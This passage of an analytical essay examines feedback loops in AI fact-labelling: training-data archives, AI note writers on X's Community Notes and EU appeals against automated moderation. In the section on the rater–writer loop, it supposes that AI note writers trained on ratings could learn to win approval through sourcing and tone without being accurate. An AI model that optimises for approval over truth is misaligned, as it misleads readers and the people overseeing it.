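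Neither test shows what the models learned in training. A researcher could investigate this by switching off web search and comparing models trained before and after the network began publishing a particular story. The answer would affect the remedy. A fact-checker can help by publishing one accurate article if chatbots find the network's pages through search, but if models have learned the falsehood, the article may not help until a developer trains on it.

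### What would break a loop

Dated, unaltered archives would preserve the evidence a filter rejects. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest setting real data aside while it is still plentiful online, and point out that the leading laboratories have already collected it. Archives also help auditors detect feedback loops. Visokay and colleagues could measure the rise of AI text because Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, and DiResta and Robertson could check Grokipedia's omissions only because the Internet Archive had saved its pages. An auditor could follow one disputed claim through such snapshots and see whether its share of the text changes after a new filter comes into use. However, an archive from 2021 contains nothing about later events, and it protects later models only if developers train on it without applying the same biased filter.

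Records of where text came from would help with newer material. Shumailov and colleagues call on the companies that build and use language models to share this information. The alternative, detecting AI text afterwards, works unevenly. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only about 15 percent of the AI text in languages other than English. Records could also show that forty pages repeating a claim all copied it from one chatbot answer, so a developer could count them as one source. Publishers of cheaply produced AI pages have little reason to label them honestly, so the records would be most complete for text that developers generate themselves.

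Developers could also store each factual label with its reasons, the evidence, the date and the version of the model that assigned it. Suppose a labeller accepts bixonimania as a real disease because of the journal article that cited the hoax. If the journal withdraws the article, the developer can find every label that relied on it, withdraw those labels and recheck the pages. A quality score alone would not allow this search. Storing reasons for every page would be expensive, so developers could start with pages about medicine and elections. The log must also keep the original decision when its status changes, which Grokipedia's log did not do. Withdrawing a label can keep the error out of the next training set, but it does not repair a model that has already learned the error.

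## AI-written fact-checks on X and the people who rate them

Community Notes on X has a feedback loop that outsiders can partly observe, because X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. A note correcting a post is shown to all users only if contributors' ratings give it Helpful status. In September 2025, X accepted the first AI note writer, an automated account that proposes notes for people to rate. By June 2026, X's own AI system was writing more than half of the notes shown to all users, and X had trained parts of it on earlier ratings.

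### How ratings decide which notes appear

Contributors rate a note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which the software counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. A plain average would let the larger political camp decide. The software instead looks for the numbers that best explain everyone's ratings through this formula, which *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out:

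predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Approval from a rater who marks most notes Helpful counts for less. The software represents each rater's viewpoint as a number on a single scale, which it infers from who tends to agree with whom. Nobody has to state a political opinion, but negative numbers mostly go to left-leaning raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters, as Li and Bakker explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026).

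A note's helpfulness score measures the support that raters' leniency and viewpoint don't explain. The score must be at least 0.40 for the note to get Helpful status, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) adds that the note's viewpoint score must be between −0.5 and 0.5. A note with a helpfulness score of −0.08 or below becomes Not Helpful, and notes with scores in between keep the label "Needs More Ratings".

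Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Ninety have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1, nobody is unusually lenient, and the average across the site is 0.2.

| | Right-leaning raters who approve | Left-leaning raters who approve | Overall approval | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note both sides like | 63 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

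For the one-sided note, the formula must give 1 for right-leaning raters and 0 for left-leaning raters. A helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5 produce these values, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The one-sided note fails despite having 90 percent approval, even though the other note passes with 70 percent.

The software also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, so that a few enthusiastic ratings aren't enough for a note to pass. *Needs More Ratings* likens this to adding about nine "ghost" ratings of zero helpfulness. On that rough comparison, the note that both sides like would score 0.5 × *n*/(*n* + 9) after *n* ratings. It would fail with 22 ratings, scoring about 0.35, and pass with 51, scoring about 0.43.

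The label "Needs More Ratings" can mean that too few people have rated a note. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, explains that the label also covers notes with dozens of ratings whose support comes mostly from one side.

### How an AI note reaches the raters

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the route for AI-written notes. They belong to the Community Notes team, so they are assessing their own product.

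Anyone can build an AI note writer, but it must first submit 50 trial notes that pass automatic checks. At least 95 percent of the notes need links that load, and a classifier must rate at least 98 percent as not abusive. Enough notes must also score well on ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether raters would think a note answers the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these checks tests whether a note is true, so a note that called bixonimania a real disease and linked to the journal article that cited the hoax could pass. Of 65 accounts that began the process, 32 published notes. Of the other 33, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and the rest submitted too few trial notes or qualified and never published.

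X then limits how many notes an account can submit, according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all recent notes

An AI writer's hit rate is the percentage of its notes rated Helpful minus the percentage rated Not Helpful. A hit rate of 10 percent allows it to submit 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500. Among human notes with a decision or at least ten ratings, 10.4 percent are Helpful and 9.0 percent Not Helpful, a hit rate of 1.4 percent. An AI writer with that rate could submit only about five notes a day, so an operator who wants to publish in bulk must predict what raters will approve.

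The AI writers get the posts they check from feeds that X sorts by demand. Users create the demand when they request a note or ask Grok whether a post is true. In June 2026 the smallest feed had 428 posts a day and the largest had 24,389, and only writers with a good record could see the larger feeds.

X's own system, the Community Writer, handles these posts in four steps:

1. A model predicts which posts will end up with a Helpful note and drops most of the others. It kept 17 percent of the largest feed.
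2. Two versions of Grok research the remaining posts on the web and on X, and draft notes. Either can decline if a post needs no correction or good sources are missing. One version, CN Grok, has had extra training on what people previously found helpful.
3. Other models, called rejectors, discard drafts that they expect to fail. One has learned from past Community Notes data. Another compares each draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures. A third checks pictures in the post against screenshots of the sources.
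4. Once a note is up for rating, a deletion model checks its ratings every minute and withdraws it if failure looks likely. Three ratings can be enough.

In the four weeks from 2 June 2026, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes. According to Miller and colleagues' table, it submitted notes about 40,000 times, and about 3,600 posts ended up with a Helpful one. It accounted for 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of Helpful ones, but its notes received only 22 percent of ratings.

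Speed is an advantage of AI-written notes. *Needs More Ratings* cites research in which notes appeared only after a post had received roughly 80 percent of its engagement. The Community Writer had the first surviving note on 60 percent of the posts where both it and someone else proposed notes. X showed 86 percent more Helpful notes a day in September 2026 than just before it admitted AI writers.

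Miller and colleagues also report that no human had proposed a note on 42 percent of the posts with Helpful notes. They take this to mean that people saw the AI's note, liked it and saw no need for another. That may be true of some people, but others may never have seen the post, or may have given up competing with a faster writer.

### The loop between the raters and the writer

Ratings train the models that choose posts, write notes, filter drafts and delete failed notes. Raters see only the notes that survive, and their reactions are used in later training. The model that writes notes may therefore drift towards whatever raters like, as the models in Ferbach and colleagues' experiments drifted towards their selectors' preferences.

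This may do little harm as long as raters like accurate notes. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97 percent of the examined notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but it dates from 2024, before the AI writers arrived. A system that drafts 240,000 notes can systematically learn which features win approval, unlike a person who writes a few a month, and good sources and a neutral tone may win approval for a wrong note too. There is no evidence that this has happened on a large scale. Miller and colleagues can't rule it out, because they measured how often raters approved the notes, not how often the notes were right.

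The model that chooses posts has a different weakness. If raters seldom agree about a certain kind of claim, the model learns that notes on it fail and skips similar posts, so raters get fewer notes on which they might have agreed. The model already filters out some posts that deserve a note by the raters' own standard. The largest feed contained 73.4 percent of the posts on which people wrote a Helpful note, but only 55.8 percent remained after the model made its selection, so about a quarter of those in the feed never reached Grok from that feed.

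The deletion model saves raters' time in the same way, but its mistakes go unnoticed because nobody learns whether a note that three people disliked would have won over the next thirty. X could find out by keeping a random 1 or 2 percent of the notes the model would delete and counting how many recover. X already sends raters a second draft on a random 10 percent of posts where both versions of Grok produce an acceptable note, so the experiment would be a small change.

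### AI and human notes on the same posts

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built their own AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and an OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, decided whether a note was warranted and wrote it. The model wrote no note for 29.0 percent of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and none for another 6.9 percent because there was too little evidence. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two sets of notes 108,169 ratings. The raters could tell which notes were AI-written because X labels them.

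Of the AI's notes, 13.07 percent became Helpful, compared with 18.02 percent of the human notes. But X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had questioned it, while people could write at once. Where both kinds of note existed, 66 percent of the human notes were older than the AI's. The median AI note got 22 ratings and the median human note got 51. As in the worked example, this difference in ratings could decide the status of an otherwise identical note.

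Li and Bakker analysed the individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rater near the political centre gave human notes about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more. When they allowed for differences between posts, the advantage was 0.07. AI notes had an advantage of about 0.10 with neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 with right-leaning ones, which could be due to chance. Li and Bakker nevertheless describe the AI notes as better received across the political spectrum. The gap matters in a system that requires agreement between the two sides.

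The researchers also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, and the share reaching Helpful status no longer differed significantly. When the same person rated both an AI and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71.0 percent of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8 percent of the time, and the human note was rated higher 13.2 percent of the time. This lead is small, but it still counts in the AI's favour because the AI started late and had no access to existing notes.

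The reasons raters ticked are more informative than the scores. Raters credited AI notes with better sources and complained less often about bias and speculation. Among people who criticised a note, 24.0 percent called the AI's incorrect and 22.6 percent the human's, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI notes' advantage seems to come from sourcing and tone, with no sign that raters found them more accurate. Critics also called the AI notes unnecessary more often than the human ones (36.6 percent versus 25.7 percent). The AI writer tended to read posts literally and correct jokes. Its lead was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find, and it had little or no lead on posts about AI-generated content.

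The R Street study used a cruder comparison and found a result more favorable to AI. It covered all 24 AI accounts active from September 2025 to March 2026, which wrote 31,464 of the 423,915 notes studied. Of all notes, 18.0 percent of those by AI and 8.9 percent of those by people became Helpful. Among notes that received a final verdict, the figures were 88.8 percent for AI and 68.5 percent for people. R Street calculated that AI notes used 304 ratings for every Helpful note, compared with 908 for human notes.

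These figures aren't directly comparable because people and AI writers do different jobs. People can write a note on any post, however obscure, and many use notes to report cryptocurrency scams. AI writers choose from posts that users have already questioned. R Street also found that 17.6 percent of human notes defend a post as not misleading. AI writers can't submit such notes, and X never gives them Helpful status, so they count as failures whatever their quality. Leaving them out raises the human success rate from 8.9 to about 10.9 percent. The same rule lowers the human figure among notes with a verdict, because X can reject a defending note but can't approve it.

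R Street also estimated that 7,040 AI notes lacked ratings and that about 6,193 of them would become Helpful if people rated them. This assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that attracted attention, which seems too optimistic because, as Miller and colleagues point out, contributors are free not to rate notes they find unhelpful. R Street's proposal to send raters to the writers with the best record would save time, but it would also reinforce the feedback loop by giving new writers even fewer chances.

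Since Li and Bakker's test, the late start has largely disappeared for X's own writer. In June 2026, posts in the largest feed had a median age of about three hours, compared with ten hours in the smallest, and a tenth of the largest feed's posts arrived within nine minutes. Even so, about 9 percent of the Community Writer's notes become Helpful, counting deleted notes as failures. DiResta and Indicator's editors, in *Briefing* (2026), consider this rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and worse than that of some of the most prolific human writers.

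### What outsiders found in the data and code

X says on its help page that it publishes the algorithm and data so that anyone can audit them, and people have done so. The release of 1 October 2026 contains 3.1 million notes and 235 million ratings, far more than outsiders can see of AI Overviews or training-data filters.

In May 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, used these records to show that eight AI accounts had written 50.3 percent of all visible notes in the first three weeks of the month. The records didn't show who ran the accounts, which became clear only when X's engineers published their paper and code. DiResta and her co-writers found that the six accounts behind the Community Writer wrote more than 90 percent of AI notes in September, and 55 percent of all Helpful notes. They argue that X created the programme to give up the power to decide what counts as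 misinformation, and has since taken back much of that power.

Miller and colleagues stress that their system uses the same public interface and obeys the same quotas as everyone else's. This is a fair answer to a charge of cheating, but the competition is still unequal. DiResta points out that X can use Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders pay. X's terms also forbid developers from using its content to train or fine-tune a frontier model, which could prevent a rival from copying CN Grok.

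The records also show that raters rarely reach a decision. DiResta reports that 88 percent of all notes are stuck at "Needs More Ratings", a share that has hardly changed in three years. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of the stuck notes had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum needed to succeed. If both figures hold, just under half of all notes have too few ratings to succeed, and about four in ten have enough ratings but not enough agreement. More AI notes won't help with either problem unless they are better at persuading raters on both sides.

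The scoring code also allows Helpful status only for notes that call a post misleading, according to Wack and Warren's line-by-line reading in *Fact-check?*. A note confirming that a post is accurate therefore cannot appear, however well people rate it. X stopped assigning statuses to such notes in March 2022 because raters often thought the notes were unnecessary. It later partly resumed assigning them, and says it plans to allow Helpful status eventually.

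The researchers collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok to check a post. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true. If Grok was right, about half of these posts deserved a confirmation. Community Notes contributors had written 2,981 confirmations on the questioned posts, and raters marked them Helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6 percent versus 50.0 percent). X displayed none of the confirmations. A doctor who posts that bixonimania is a hoax can therefore be corrected by Community Notes but not supported.

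The 51.4 percent figure is based on Grok's own verdicts, and Grok makes mistakes. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's model judge a sample of the same posts. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. The two models may make the same errors, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Even if the actual figure were ten points lower, the finding would still stand, because a system that can show only one kind of verdict leaves many of these users without an answer.

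The same data points to possible mistakes in the notes. Of the posts Grok rated false, 7.0 percent had a displayed note calling them misleading, compared with 1.6 percent of the posts it rated true. These shares imply that Grok rated about one in five of the posts with both such a note and a clear Grok verdict as true. Over a third of the notes on those posts disputed only the framing or a detail, not the main claim. That leaves roughly a hundred cases in which Grok and a displayed note contradict each other. At least one of the two is wrong in each case, and a fact-checker could check them all in a few weeks.

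Anyone could run a larger audit without X's permission. If about 3 percent of Helpful notes are wrong, a random sample of about 1,100 would measure the error rate to within one percentage point. An auditor could sample AI and human notes separately, and repeat the audit every six months to see whether training on ratings makes the notes more accurate or only more popular. The reference labels would be the main expense, because the public files contain only raters' opinions of the notes, and someone would have to check the claims independently.

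### How much the raters control

Miller and colleagues call human contributors "the core and ultimate authority of Community Notes". This is accurate for the last step, because an AI-written note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree approve it, a stricter condition than any Google applies to an AI Overview. This condition has stopped bad notes, including one proposed in October 2025 that wrongly said an MSNBC clip of a crowd in Boston was from 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of the draft spread anyway and that Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim in a post he later deleted.

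Raters have the final say, but only over notes that reach them. The Community Writer submitted about one in six of its drafts, selected by X's models. The public files don't contain the rejected drafts, so an outsider can't check whether the system discards more notes about one party, or about X's owner. X has published the prompts and much of the code, so an auditor could look for an instruction to do this, but a bias that the models learned from past ratings would not appear in a prompt. X could settle the question by releasing a random sample of rejected drafts with the posts they answered.

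Raters also judge whether a note is helpful, while an auditor would ask whether it is accurate. An accurate note about a joke is unhelpful, and a mistaken note with three good-looking links may seem very helpful to someone who doesn't open them. The experiments on AI explanations suggest that many people wouldn't. Many raters with different politics see each note on Community Notes, so someone is likely to object to a partisan error. But no political group has a particular reason to object to an error unrelated to politics, such as a wrong date for a photograph.

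The requirement for agreement can block a correct note on a heated partisan claim. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with screenshots of the Associated Press website as it updated its vote totals. The AP, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the rumour. Both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none won enough agreement to appear. AI may improve the odds somewhat, although most notes still fail. R Street found that 15.8 percent of AI notes on politics were rated Helpful, compared with 5.7 percent of human ones.

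Simulations suggest this is a general weakness. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated raters and notes of known quality, and found that it suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes. Lowering the 0.40 threshold would let through more helpful notes, but also more bad ones.

Giving people a larger part in the writing may not help. X has tested notes that an AI drafts and people help refine. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that 1.8 percent of these notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1 percent of AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes. The three groups may cover different posts and attract different numbers of ratings, so this doesn't prove that people made the drafts worse.

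This system depends on volunteers who keep rating. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings had all fallen below the levels projected from the trend before Grok's introduction. If users ask Grok instead and the remaining raters mostly grade X's own AI, a smaller group will hold the "ultimate authority" over more fact-checks.

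Professional fact-checkers who took part in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought that community notes could add context quickly and cover more claims than professionals can, but complained of uneven quality, possible bias and slow publication. They expected AI writers to add speed and volume, but also factual errors that people would need to catch. They would leave simpler claims to the community and keep complex or high-stakes ones for professionals. Fact-checkers stand to benefit from that division, especially since Meta ended its payments to them in the United States. But it is consistent with Li and Bakker's results, in which the AI writer did well on claims that authoritative sources had already settled.

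AI note writers also rely on professional fact-checkers. R Street lists Snopes, AFP Fact Check and PolitiFact among the sources AI notes cite most. DiResta found out why when she built a note writer for the 2026 midterm elections. State and local government websites often block bots, so when hers can't read an election office's own explanation of a rumour, it has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same facts on a page it can open.

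## What appeals against automated moderation reveal

A user who gets a wrong Community Note can still dispute it under their own post, but a user whose post the platform deletes has to appeal. The European Union requires large platforms to publish how often these appeals succeed.

Few of these disputes are about whether a claim is true. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 percent of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most of those terms concern things like nudity, spam and hate speech. TikTok has said that misinformation accounts for about 1 percent of its video removals in Europe. On YouTube, it accounted for about 3 percent of removals worldwide in the second quarter of 2022,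 based on the counts in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*. Appeals are therefore evidence about truth-labelling mostly by analogy, because they show how well people can find and correct a classifier's mistakes, whatever it is meant to detect.

### Three steps under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives users a way to contest a decision in three steps:

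1. The platform must send the user a statement of reasons, which says what it restricted, why, and whether it used automation. This applies to posts it demotes as well as posts it deletes. A copy goes into a public database.
2. The user can complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint by automation alone. People whose reports of bad content the platform rejected can complain too.
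3. The user can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified. The platform pays the costs and must cooperate in good faith, but the decision does not bind it.

Users can also go to court. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) report in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that eleven out-of-court dispute bodies were operating by September 2026 and that none charged users.

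In the first two years, users contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. Outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decision in 39.1 percent of them. These totals are from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which uses the first reports in a common EU format. TikTok reversed 46.2 percent and YouTube 9.6 percent. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. The bodies had ruled on 7,770, and 85.5 percent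 of those rulings went against the platform.

### Wins by default

The jump from 52 to 85.5 percent in half a year probably has little to do with the quality of moderation. An outside body can judge a deleted post only if the platform sends it a copy, and platforms often don't.

Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish body that handles disputes about six social networks, asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the Centre can rule for the user by default, which it started doing on a large scale in August 2025. The table compares its *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025) with its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, which overlap by five months.

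| | November 2024 to August 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,565 | 10,285 |
| Platform overturned after review | 25% | 17% |
| Platform upheld after review | 23% | 12% |
| User won by default | 52% | 72% |
| Overturned, as a share of cases reviewed | about 52% | 59% |

Users won 77 percent of cases in the first period and 88 percent in the second if defaults count as wins, but only a little over half of those decided on the merits. The gap is smaller at User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found against the platform in 84.4 percent of concluded cases and in 72.1 percent of those that received a substantive legal review. Eder and Russo work for User Rights.

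Default rulings are most common when a platform has suspended an account. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of them. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content. A default ruling puts some pressure on the platform, but nobody has examined whether the suspension was justified. The Centre says it hears every week from users frustrated by the process.

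### Rulings on misinformation

According to its second report, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 310 cases in which a user wanted a platform to remove alleged misinformation, and sided with the user in 96 of them, or 31 percent. It sided with the user in 70 percent of cases about reported hate speech. It reviewed only 12 cases in which a platform had removed a post as misinformation, and apparently upheld every removal. With so few cases, the true share of wrong removals among such disputes could still be 20 percent.

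Platforms look better at handling misinformation than hate speech on these numbers, but the Centre judges whether a decision fits the platform's own rules, which allow many false statements. A post that recommends screen filters against bixonimania could be false and still break no rule, so a ruling for the platform doesn't mean that the post was true.

One of the successful disputes came from International Media Support, a media development charity. It had reported a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say things about Russian missile attacks that they had not said. The Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. TikTok had not removed it by mid-April 2026.

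Some moderation mistakes that affect accurate information are recorded under categories other than misinformation. TikTok removed a video in which a fact-checker explained how to avoid misinformation about conflict in the Middle East, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* The stated reason was "violent and criminal behaviour". Full Fact appealed and lost, so TikTok would presumably count this in its statistics as a correct removal for violence.

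### What platforms report about their own systems

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the public database, using all 630 million statements of reasons that eight large social networks had submitted. The two sources should describe the same decisions.

Platforms' reported counts of moderation actions often don't match the database. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database has 169 million. Excluding advertisements, YouTube reported 30 million, but the database has 0.17 million. Facebook's figures are much closer, with 172 million reported and 184 million in the database.

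The share of automated decisions is just as uncertain. TikTok marked about 91 percent of its statements as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had acted on the day the content appeared. The common format makes such contradictions easy to find, which was one of the Commission's aims in introducing it.

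Platforms must also report how accurate their automated systems are. In the table below, recall is the share of rule-breaking content that a system catches.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's recall figure would mean that its software misses nearly everything. That is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that software first flagged 93 percent of the videos YouTube removed in mid-2022, so YouTube is probably measuring something else. Outsiders can't check any of these figures against the database, because it describes each decision but neither includes nor identifies the post.

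### Who appeals

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, and 5 percent of the removals are wrong. One in ten of the 5,000 wronged users appeals, for a total of 500 appeals. Of the 95,000 users whose posts did break the rules, 1 percent appeal, adding 950. A reviewer who never makes a mistake then overturns 500 of 1,450 decisions, or 34 percent. The overturn rate is almost seven times the error rate, and 4,500 wrong removals remain uncorrected.

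With *e* for the share of removals that are wrong, *w* for the share of wronged users who appeal and *r* for the share of other users who appeal:

overturn rate = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

An outsider can't calculate *e* from the overturn rate alone. The next table keeps *r* at 1 percent and varies the other two.

| Removals that are wrong | Wronged users who appeal | Appeals | Overturn rate | Errors left uncorrected |
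|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 1,510 | 34% | 480 |
| 5% | 10% | 1,450 | 34% | 4,500 |
| 20% | 2.1% | 1,220 | 34% | 19,580 |

These three platforms would publish nearly identical statistics, although the last makes 20 times as many mistakes as the first. If the reviewer in the middle row carelessly missed 40 percent of the errors, the overturn rate would fall to 21 percent, and the platform could present the drop as an improvement. Automation bias makes such carelessness quite likely.

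YouTube's low reversal rate doesn't prove that it moderates better than TikTok. YouTube may receive more weak complaints, or reject more good ones. By Maynard's count, it also issued about 1.5 million suspensions in the same half-year for repeatedly filing unfounded complaints. Those suspensions may reduce the number of unfounded complaints, but they may also deter people with a good case.

TikTok restored fewer than 5 percent of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025, and has cited this as evidence of its accuracy. But the rate could be low because TikTok made few mistakes or because few users appealed.

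Successful appeals suggest a minimum for the number of errors. TikTok's reversal rate implies that it reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025. If its systems were right 97.6 percent of the time, as it reports, only about 6.2 million of its 259 million actions would be mistakes. The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, because some reversals may be partial or concern decisions that people made. But many wronged users never complain, so the true number of mistakes should be well above the number of reversals. TikTok's precision figure therefore looks too high, and checking a random sample of removals would show whether it is.

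The price of an appeal also affects who makes one. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory game that imitated content moderation, and found that an outside dispute body made the platform's decisions more accurate. The body's rulings were binding, and users paid a noticeable fee, which the platform reimbursed only if they won. The final DSA made the rulings non-binding and the fee optional, and competition between the bodies drove the fee to zero. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the system now rewards quantity over quality. They work with a group of platforms that pay for these disputes, so they have an interest in reducing the number, but they are right that the experiment tested a different system.

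A fee would also make overturn rates harder to interpret. Suppose that, in the example, it cut the share of wronged users who appeal from 10 to 5 percent, and the share of everyone else who appeals from 1 to 0.1 percent. The reviewer would then see 345 appeals instead of 1,450 and overturn 72 percent of them. Reviewing would cost much less, but 4,750 errors would remain instead of 4,500.

### Falsehoods that nobody appeals

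Authors can appeal only when a platform acts on their posts, so these appeals don't cover false claims that a classifier lets through. The platform sends no statement of reasons for those. Taken at face value, Facebook's precision and recall mean that for every 100 posts its systems rightly act on, they wrongly act on about 4 and miss about 92 that they should have acted on.

The DSA lets readers contest a missed falsehood, but only after they have recognised it, reported it and had the report rejected. They must then care enough to complain. Very few people get that far. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* records 153 appeals on Tumblr in one reporting period, but 144 of them did not challenge a decision on an earlier report. Of the other nine, Automattic rejected eight and approved one.

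Disputes about content left up are much more common at Appeals Centre Europe, where they make up 39 percent of eligible cases, largely because organisations search for such content. Three groups that monitor hate speech in Slovakia, Poland and the Balkan diaspora brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 cases that the Centre reviewed. As a result, hate speech accounts for 1,433 of the reviewed cases and misinformation for 310. This difference reflects what campaigners search for, so it can't be used to judge which kind of content platforms miss more often.

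Public authorities don't fill the gap, since a false statement is not usually illegal in itself. Meta (2025) counted 1,965 orders from authorities in EU countries to act against illegal content on Facebook, and classed none as concerning misinformation.

### YouTube in spring 2020

Appeals are more informative when a platform suddenly changes how it makes decisions. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers at home. Normally, YouTube's software flags a video and a person decides whether to remove it. Reviewers reject millions of these flags every quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, or let the software remove many videos on its own. It chose the second option, knowing that more harmless videos would be removed.

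YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June, which it said was more than double the number in the previous quarter. Removals for suspected violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. Reinstatements rose from 41,000 to 161,000, so the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25 to 50 percent.

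Once nobody checked the decisions of YouTube's moderation software, removals and appeals both roughly doubled, while reinstatements almost quadrupled. The software probably made more mistakes without that check, and YouTube says it accepted lower accuracy in some areas. The comparison is good evidence that human checks had been preventing wrong removals.

The number of videos reinstated on appeal is poor evidence of how many removals were wrong, because not every wronged user appeals. The 161,000 reinstated videos are 1.4 percent of the removals. If half of the wronged users appealed, about 3 percent of removals were wrong, but if only one in ten did, the figure is about 14 percent. People's willingness to appeal also seems to have changed. Removals doubled, but unsuccessful appeals rose by only about a third, from 125,000 to 164,000. One reason may be that YouTube mostly stopped issuing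 strikes, which count towards the loss of a channel, for videos it removed without human review. A user with no strike has less to gain from an appeal, whether or not the removal was right.

The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the same quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), so removals rose only 27 percent over the year.

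YouTube promised to move its reviewers back to the most important areas as they returned to work. By the second quarter of 2022, removals had fallen to 4.4 million, though software still flagged 93 percent of them first. Human confirmation may explain part of the fall, but the rules, the software and the uploads could also have changed over those two years. Misinformation removals can't be tracked separately over this period, because YouTube counted them together with spam and scams until 2022.

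### What makes an appeal work

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about. The notice that the DSA requires is especially valuable for demoted posts, because a demotion is otherwise hard to detect. Users also need to know where to take a complaint next. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms have kept the outside bodies "Europe's best-kept secret", which may help explain why so few complaints reach them.

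The notice has to give a reason that the user can answer, which for a truth label means naming the disputed claim and the evidence against it. If a platform labels the doctor's post about bixonimania "false" without explanation, the doctor can only insist that it is true. But if the label cites the journal article that described the disease as real, the doctor can reply that the article relied on a hoax.

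The reviewer then has to see that reply. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could neither explain their appeals nor submit evidence. On 30 November 2026 it made a set of Meta's promises legally binding. Meta has four months to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). A reviewer may need only the picture to settle a dispute about nudity, but most of the evidence in a dispute about a fact lies outside the post, so a reviewer who gets no attachments is close to guessing.

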